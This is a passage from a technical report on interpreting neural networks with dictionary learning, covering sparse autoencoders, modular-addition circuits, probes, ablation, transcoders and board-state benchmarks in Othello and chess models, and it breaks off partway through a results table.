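# Finding the Features a Neural Network Relies On When No Reference Algorithm Is Known: Dictionary Learning as a General Method

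## The problem of interpreting a model without a known algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions or billions of them. People choose the network's layout and the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand.

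That aim is easiest to pursue when people already have an algorithm for the task, as they do for sorting a list. They have none for telling from DNA fragments in a blood sample whether someone has Alzheimer's disease, though a network may still do it well. Researchers can use dictionary learning in both situations. It breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler components, only a few of which are active for any one input, and it doesn't need labels that specify what to look for. When there is no known algorithm to check the components against, it is difficult to decide whether they are real, whether the network uses them, and whether they amount to new knowledge.

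### What a reference algorithm provides

A reference algorithm is a known procedure whose steps an interpreter can compare with what a network computes. It gives the interpreter a list of variables to look for. For example, one way to sort numbers is to count how many others are smaller than each number, which gives its place in the sorted list. If a network sorts this way, the counts should appear somewhere in its internal activity. The reference also gives the interpreter a way to test the interpretation. Changing one of the counts inside the network should move the corresponding number to a predictable place in the output. If the number doesn't move, that is evidence against the interpretation.

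Researchers vary in how much they know beforehand about the algorithm a network uses. At one extreme, they build the algorithm into the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs, for tasks such as sorting and checking parentheses, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The program serves as ground truth, an independent record of what the network contains, so an interpretation method that misses the program's variables has failed. But because the network is compiled rather than trained, a method that succeeds on it may not work on networks that learned their algorithms through training.

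For a textbook task, people know at least one good algorithm, but the trained network may have learned a different one. Modular addition, described below, is the standard example.

An interpreter has less to work with in route planning. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, and exact solvers can find the best one for modest numbers of cities, so an interpreter can grade a network's answers. But no textbook lists the variables in the rule of thumb that the network uses to reach those answers.

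The blood test gives the interpreter the least to work with. Doctors' diagnoses provide a label for each sample, which is enough to measure accuracy. But there is no known algorithm for detecting the disease from the DNA, and no settled theory of which properties of the DNA fragments should indicate it.

### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers for a long time, until it also answered nearly all the others correctly, and then worked out how it did so.

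The network first places each input number *a* on a circle, by computing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is a frequency that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. It then combines the two inputs by means of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

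Finally, for each candidate answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. A single frequency gives some wrong candidates almost as high a score as the right one, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. The cosines reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues ran two tests that this reading could have failed. First, they looked at the directions in the network's internal activity where cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) should appear, and found that these formulas accounted for more than 90% of the variance there. Second, they used ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect on the output. Removing the frequencies the algorithm needs reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

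Once such an algorithm has been written down, other researchers can check networks for each of its steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that receives images representing two numbers, *a* and *b*, and generates an image representing their sum. It argues that finding periodic patterns in the network would not be enough to show an algorithmic solution, because such a solution has to multiply one factor from *a* by one factor from *b*. The analysis therefore looks for those products, and finds the single factors in the attention layer and the products in the layer after it.

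A checklist can also be wrong for the network being studied. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention (the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input) and one with attention held constant. They called the algorithm above the Clock. The constant-attention network appeared to use a different one, which they called the Pizza. It averages the positions of the two inputs, giving a point inside the circle, and works out which slice the point falls in. Under the Pizza, the output score carries an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so the network should be less confident when the inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and the constant-attention network was. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about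 99% of the variance in that network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. An interpreter who knew only the Clock might have taken 75% for a decent fit with some noise.

Even this well-studied case remains unsettled. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined both kinds of network, including two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both kinds, the first-layer activity for a given frequency formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Several of the same people had reconciled the two algorithms differently in an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). There they treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations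 of one abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the overlap of the sets identifies the sum. In an old, exact version of this idea, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many different circuits (connected sets of components inside a network) can implement a single algorithm. Matching a network to a reference algorithm at one level of description can therefore leave its more detailed workings unknown.

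### Activations, features and concepts

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of a network produces for one input, or for part of an input, such as a word. Each number belongs to one neuron. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron, as researchers once hoped to do.

Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Its strength varies with the input. For example, the modular addition network has a direction whose strength follows cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), where *w* is one of the network's frequencies, and no single neuron has to represent that quantity by itself.

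A concept is a property of inputs that people can describe, such as "mentions a dog". A feature may or may not track a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both words somewhat differently. It allows for concepts that a network represents but that have no natural human description, and it counts a direction as a feature only if it affects the model's behaviour. The looser sense of "feature" is more convenient here because it leaves open whether the model uses what it encodes. A feature is then salient if the output depends on it.

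Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active for each input, they interfere little with each other. This would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, since each would help represent many features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can come to have several meanings in other ways and dictionary learning can return interpretable features even without superposition.

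### What probes can find

The traditional way to look for a concept in a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a named property from the network's activations. The researcher labels a set of examples and trains the probe on them. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

Some weaknesses of probes have partial remedies. A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising, so researchers also train it on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. To test whether the network uses the information the probe finds, they can remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

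Probes still need labels even with refinements of this kind, so they can only test for features that somebody has already thought of. In the modular addition network, one could probe for whether *a* is even, or whether *a* is larger than *b*, and learn little about how the network adds. A useful label would be something like cos(2π · 14*a*/113), which hardly anyone would write down without already suspecting the trigonometric algorithm. For route planning or a blood test, it is unclear what the corresponding labels would be.

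The argument for unsupervised discovery is that it can find features nobody has labelled in advance. Dictionary learning derives its features from the activations alone, and people try to name them afterwards. Naming them still takes human judgement, because someone has to recognise what each feature tracks.

### Encoded, relied on, and true of the world

Claims about features tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the activations encode a property, so someone can read it from them. The second is that the model relies on the property to produce its output. The third is that the property reflects something true of the world beyond the training data.

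Networks trained on modular addition show that a network can encode features it hardly uses. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the first layer encodes six frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in their Pizza network, which had three main circles and three extra ones that looked suited to correcting the main circles' errors. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training and then largely fell out of use, while staying visible in the first layer. A probe would easily have found them there.

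A network can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to what researchers want to understand. Suppose one laboratory processed the blood samples from patients and another processed those from healthy volunteers. A network could learn to tell the laboratories apart, and ablation would correctly confirm that its diagnoses depend on that feature, even though it has nothing to do with the disease. This problem does not arise in modular addition, because the trigonometric identities are theorems. In medicine and biology, researchers need samples from elsewhere or a laboratory experiment to check whether a feature reflects real biology, because analyzing the network alone cannot show this.

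### What "unknown" can mean

The word "unknown" is just as ambiguous. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use it for a concept that the researcher could not have specified beforehand as the answer to the question, even though the concept itself may be familiar. Their example is surprise. Everyone knows what it is, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

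That is a much weaker claim than that a concept is unknown to science, which would mean that no expert had described it or its connection with the outcome. To support the stronger claim, researchers have to search the literature and then test the finding independently.

A procedure can be unknown even when all its ingredients are familiar. The trigonometric identities are centuries old, but nobody knew that the networks used them to add numbers until someone analyzed the networks. Similarly, a route planner might use only distances and angles between cities, yet combine them in a way that is new to us. Even a well-labeled list of features is therefore not enough to identify the procedure.

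In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt at the outset of their work on microscope images of cells. They suggest that dictionary learning might extract high-level features only in domains that we already understand. Most of its successes have come from text, games and ordinary photographs, which people find easy to interpret, and many of the models had learned from text, directly or through image captions. The suggestion could be true for two reasons. Training on human language might be what gives a model features that match human concepts. Or the features might be there in every domain, and people might recognise only the ones they already have a name for. Finding recognisable cell types in a model trained without text would be evidence against the first explanation, but it would do little to rule out the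 second.

The report starts with Othello and chess, where the rules of the game provide ground truth. It then covers route planning, cell and ecological images, proteins and genomes, and the blood test for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have the least to check against. It next turns to language models and collections of text, where researchers can compare some features with a known answer but can test others only by their effects.

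## How dictionary learning finds features and how their influence is measured

Dictionary learning predates the networks that researchers now study with it. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why many cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and ran an algorithm that learned 192 small patterns whose weighted sums could rebuild the patches. The algorithm minimised the squared error of each rebuilt patch plus a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns. Neither term refers to edges, yet most of the learned patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions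 of greatest variance, gives patterns that extend over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like what the cells respond to.

Olshausen and Field also tried the algorithm on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. This check isn't possible for natural images or for the activations of most neural networks, because nobody knows their true components.

### The sparse autoencoder

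To apply the idea to a network, researchers replace the image patches with activations. They model each activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *Wz* + *b*

Here *x* is a vector of *d* numbers, the columns of the matrix *W* are the *m* directions in the dictionary, *z* lists one weight per direction, and *b* is a constant offset. Only a few entries of *z* are nonzero. Under superposition the dictionary needs more directions than the activation has dimensions (*m* > *d*), so there are more unknown weights than equations. If *z* did not have to be sparse, infinitely many choices of *z* would fit.

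A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns *W* and computes *z*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer language model. Their SAE has two steps:

*z* = ReLU(*V*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Wz* + *b*

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix *V* detects one feature, *c* sets each feature's threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to give the reconstruction, *x̂*. Each feature therefore has one direction for detecting it and one for writing it back. The two can differ, but Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced them to be the same in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

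Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts only the SAE, over a large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues). It minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets its strength. The columns of *W* must have a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the columns to compensate.

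The L1 penalty is a substitute for counting the non-zero weights, which gradient descent cannot do directly, and it has a side effect. Suppose a single feature of true strength *a* makes up an activation. The loss is then (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. Active features come out too weak, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the *k* largest weights and sets the rest to zero:

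*z* = TopK(*V*(*x* − *b*))

The penalty is then unnecessary, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grew with dictionary size. However, TopK assigns the same number of features to every activation, no matter how simple or complicated the input is.

### What a one-pass encoder can miss

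Three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, make a small example of superposition:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let the activation be 2*d*₁ + 1*d*₂ = (1.5, 0.866), so the correct code is (2, 1, 0). An encoder that detects each feature along its own direction computes the products of the activation with *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, which are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After ReLU only the first is nonzero, so the encoder misses *d*₂. The product with *d*₂ is 0 because the *d*₂ term contributes 1 and the *d*₁ term contributes −1. Training can find better detecting directions, but in this example no single matrix followed by ReLU gives the right code for every pair of features.

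*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore describes an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding. The encoder uses one quick calculation in place of a more exact search for the best code for each activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one setting, the features chosen by the encoder and by a classical search overlapped by about 82%. For an ordinary SAE, the search was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

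Even an exact search may not have a unique answer, because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, several sparse codes can represent an activation equally well. In this example, the three directions add up to zero, so the code (1, 0, −1) also rebuilds the activation perfectly, and only the ban on negative weights excludes it.

### K-SVD and other older solvers

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing SAEs, partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets. They were also concerned that the older methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read out. This is less of a concern with SAEs, because an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the network.

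The best-known older method is K-SVD. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for a few entries that together approximate each activation.
2. It then updates the entries one at a time. For each entry, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts what the other entries contribute, and replaces the entry with the direction that best fits the remainder.

In a post about the method, the Stanford AI Lab compares it to k-means clustering, except that each item can belong to several clusters at once.

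In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) reworked K-SVD to run on millions of activations. Learning 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations took about eight minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for plain K-SVD. They compared the result with SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their method beat the standard ReLU SAE on nearly every measure and roughly matched newer SAEs. The exception in both comparisons was how well a language model could describe the features, a weakness they suspect came from near-duplicate directions in their dictionaries. The two methods were also close on DINOv2-B, an image model. K-SVD explained 82% of the variance and the SAE 79%, while the SAE was better at isolating known concepts in single features.

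Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be near the best possible result. The agreement between the methods eases concern about the SAE's crude encoder. But both methods look for a sparse reconstruction, so their agreement isn't evidence that the features in such a reconstruction are the ones the network uses.

### Choosing the layer, the size and the sparsity

A researcher has to choose a layer before training the dictionary. Gao and colleagues used one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way through the much smaller GPT-2. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it dealt only with predicting the next word. This reasoning is based on language models and may not apply to a network that plans routes or analyzes DNA.

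Researchers also choose the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these numbers are settings, not estimates of how many features the network has. A bigger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but partly by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input would reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

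Bigger dictionaries also need more data. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under simplifying assumptions, the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so doubling the dictionary would take four times as many samples. This requirement could be a serious limit in medicine, where samples are scarce.

Theory gives some guidance on sparsity too. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured as the absolute value of their product. If the number of active features *k* satisfies

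*k* < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then the sparse code is unique and standard algorithms will find it. In the three-direction example μ is 0.5, so *k* must be below 1.5. The guarantee covers activations with one active feature but not our example, which has two. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a large dictionary the smallest possible μ is about 1/√2304, or 1/48. The guarantee then stops at 24 active features, while Valentin and colleagues used 20, 40 and 80. Recovery can still succeed beyond the limit, but the theorem no longer promises it. In practice there is a trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made them harder to explain by simple patterns of words, but matched known concepts better and made the effect of each ablation more specific.

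Some features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die this way when they did nothing to prevent it. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. A low death rate means that the dictionary is in use, but its features may still be incorrect.

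### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose that the network in the three-direction example computes its output by multiplying the activation (1.5, 0.866) by (0, 2). The output is 1.73, and the three features have very different roles in it:

| Feature | Weight | Squared error if dropped | Contribution to output | Change in output per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
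| *d*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | +1.73 |
| *d*₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

Dropping *d*₁ adds four times as much reconstruction error as dropping *d*₂, even though the output depends only on *d*₂. If an SAE had room for only one of them, training on activations like this would keep *d*₁, because the objective measures variance in the activations and does not depend on how later layers use them.

The same gap appears in large models. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activation. Deleting the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

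Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in the dictionary's training objective ignoring later layers. Because training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output, researchers can use that effect as an independent check on the feature.

### Attribution, ablation and steering

The cheapest way to estimate a feature's influence is to multiply its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output *y* changes as the feature gets stronger:

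attribution of feature *i* = *z*ᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*z*ᵢ

In the example, the gradients are 0, 1.73 and −1.73. Multiplying them by the weights 2, 1 and 0 gives attributions of 0, 1.73 and 0. One backward pass through a network gives these estimates for every feature in a layer, so the method suits a first search through thousands of features.

The estimates are exact here because the output is a simple product. In a real network, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the output were capped at 1, for instance, our activation would produce an output of exactly 1. The gradient for *d*₂ would be zero, so its attribution would be too, even though removing *d*₂ would lower the output from 1 to 0.

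Ablation avoids this error because the researcher actually makes the change. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set a feature's weight to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the activation, and then ran the rest of the model. They did this in two language models, for features whose directions suggested that they promote particular words. They paired each feature with a control feature of matching size that was active at the same place in the text but had no such link to a set of words. The control matters because removing anything large from an activation is likely to disturb the output somewhat. Ablating the chosen feature changed the score of its expected word more than ablating the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text where it was strongest, so the results do not show how much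 it matters on ordinary text.

Ablation can miss information that the network also holds elsewhere, and it can set a feature to a value that never occurs with the rest of the activation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies in values from a different input. Their model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. They took feature strengths from a run with Vanessa in Bob's place, inserted them into the run with Bob, and measured how close the output came to that of the Vanessa run. They needed to patch fewer SAE features than principal components to get equally close, so the SAE had isolated the relevant information more tightly.

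Steering adds to a feature instead of removing it, and can reveal influence that attribution and ablation miss on a given input. In the example, *d*₃ is inactive, so its attribution is zero and there is nothing to ablate, but adding one unit of it would cancel the whole output. A successful steering experiment shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the network uses it on natural inputs. A large addition may also push the activation into a range that never occurs otherwise.

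All these results describe only the inputs tested. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature. Observing this on one input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs helps with general claims but hides what happened on any one of them.

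### Training on downstream effects

Another approach builds influence into the training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) insert the SAE's output into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and add the usual sparsity penalty to get the training loss. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation, so in the three-direction example, keeping *d*₁ would not lower it.

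In GPT-2, an end-to-end SAE needed about 28 active features per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 69 for an ordinary SAE with a similar loss of performance. This difference suggests that many ordinary SAE features describe patterns in the data that the model barely uses.

But an SAE trained only to match the final predictions may have reached them by a different route, since activations in the later layers differed considerably from the original model's. The features also varied between training runs. Braun and colleagues largely fixed both problems by adding a penalty for errors in the later layers, which raised the number of active features to about 37. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. They also lose part of the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued, because the SAEs are now trained to preserve the model's predictions. And since the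 objective covers the whole training set, a researcher still needs attribution or ablation to find out which features produced a particular answer.

Transcoders change the objective in a different way. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position by itself. It sits between the features that go in and those that come out, and makes the connections between them hard to trace. Dunefsky and colleagues train a transcoder, a wider and sparser network, to take the MLP's input and predict its output:

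*L* = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of a feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same position, splits into two factors:

*z*ᵢ(*x*) · (*w*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

The first factor is the strength of feature *i* on the current input. The second is the product of the direction that *i* writes and the direction that *j* detects. This product is the same for every input, so researchers can read general connections from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to work out which tokens would most activate a feature in GPT-2. These included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they inferred that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

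These connections hold for the original model only to the extent that the transcoder matches it. A transcoder is also trained to predict the output of one MLP rather than the model's final answer, so some of its features may capture variance that later layers don't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes both single-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, which predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

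In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. In late layers, these copies typically made up around half of all feature activity. They also built a simpler substitute that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and applies one learned linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

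Neurons did worse on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted it. The example that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. Yet the neurons had near-perfect probing scores, so a high probing score is weak evidence that a unit represents a concept.

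### Working out what a feature means

Once researchers know that a feature matters, they usually look at the inputs that activate it most to find out what it tracks. Cunningham and colleagues studied one feature that responded mainly to apostrophes. The main effect of ablating it was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, which is consistent with how often "s" follows an apostrophe in English.

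Looking only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more coherent than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons looked about as coherent as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but clearly less coherent when the examples also included weaker ones.

Researchers often have a language model describe features because there can be millions of them, too many to inspect by hand. Cunningham and colleagues showed a model some text with a feature's activations on it, asked for a description of the feature, then had the model use that description to predict activations on new text. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five features in one dictionary, scores ranged from −0.11 for the description "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for a description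 of a feature as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to names.

This kind of scoring tends to be too kind to broad labels. EleutherAI, an AI research group, discussed the problem in a 2024 post, using a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, and can earn a high score although it also covers many in which it isn't. EleutherAI tried several other tests:

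- In detection, a language model reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- In generation, it writes new passages from the label, and the researchers check whether they activate the feature.

Many labels failed the generation test, either because the label was poor or because the model writing the passages was at fault. Labels based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly were too narrow, and examples from the feature's whole activation range gave better ones. EleutherAI put the cost of automatically labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

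Some features have no useful description in terms of their inputs. EleutherAI found one that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model could not explain it until it was given the tokens the feature promoted ("her", "she", "herself"). Features in the middle of a computation may be even harder to describe, because there may be no obvious pattern in either the input or the output. This matters most when there is no reference algorithm, because researchers then hope to discover the intermediate steps.

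Human judges can recognise more, but they can also convince themselves of a pattern that isn't there. To avoid favouring transcoders, their own method, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features and judged each without knowing its source. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The test was fair to both methods, but the judges recorded only whether they thought they saw a pattern, and they had no separate way to confirm it.

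For specialised data, the judge needs to be an expert. Valentin and colleagues could label their image features automatically because general-purpose models describe everyday photographs well, but those models may not be able to describe what distinguishes two cells under a microscope. A biologist can, but could also find something in common among almost any ten cells. To guard against that, researchers can mix in controls, hide which examples are which, and test the biologist's label on new images.

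## Othello and chess: known board states and new chess concepts

Board games allow a firmer check on a feature than a judge's opinion of what it means. The rules determine the position after any list of moves, so researchers can compare the feature's activity with what stood on every square. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran this check on two small transformers, one for Othello and one for chess, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Board games fall between synthetic data, where researchers know every true feature because they planted them, and ordinary text, where they have no list of the true features.

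In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The Othello model, OthelloGPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The chess model has the same architecture, with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and learned from 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Both models were trained only to predict the next item in a written list of moves, and they received neither the rules nor the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the board from both models' activations.

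That earlier work also showed how much a probe's success depends on its labels. In the chess model, probes failed when pieces were labelled white or black, but succeeded when they were labelled as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Someone who tried only the colours might have concluded that the model had no simple record of the board. Most of the interpretable SAE features that Karvonen and colleagues found were also relative to the player to move. Training the SAEs required no such labels, though by then researchers knew to look for this pattern.

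### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer. They then listed yes-or-no properties of the board. For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For Othello, two kinds of disc on 64 squares give 128. A second chess list covers rules and strategy, such as whether the player to move is in check or can still castle.

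To compare a feature with a property, they count the feature as "on" when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Precision, *P*, is the share of "on" cases in which the property holds. Recall, *R*, is the share of cases with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Coverage takes the single best feature for each property and averages the scores over the list of properties, *G*:

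coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ over *g* in *G* of [max over features *i* of F1(*i*, *g*)]

A coverage of 1 would mean that every property on the list has its own perfect detector.

Board reconstruction uses all the features together. In one set of 1,000 games, the researchers match each feature to every board property it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature matched to it is on, then compute the F1 score of the predicted board against the real one.

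Coverage and reconstruction can differ widely. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and four features are each on in a different 100 of those 400, depending on where the pawns are. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4, which is also the coverage for this property. But together the four features mark all 400 positions, so the reconstruction is perfect.

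The best scores for pieces and discs were as follows:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board without labels, but they missed some of what the activations contain, which the probes show is a nearly complete board. The low scores for the random model show that the SAEs were picking up something the trained models had learned. The chess figures are less precise than they look, because Karvonen and colleagues' breakdown by concept gives lower best scores for the same piece positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

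Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. The model may store the board this way, or the SAE's training objective may favor such features, because one feature for a common pair of pieces incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

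Part of the gap for Othello comes from the scoring. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used the same measures in *From States to Dynamics* and point out that Othello coverage is averaged over 192 properties, 64 of which concern empty squares and add nothing to the score. The maximum is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. If this applies to the 0.52 in the table, the average over the other 128 properties is about 0.78, and single features track discs considerably better than the published figure suggests.

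### When a good score means little

An untrained model gives a useful baseline because some properties are easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues report these scores for the second chess list:

| Property of the player to move | Probe, trained model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
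| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attacks major pieces with a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
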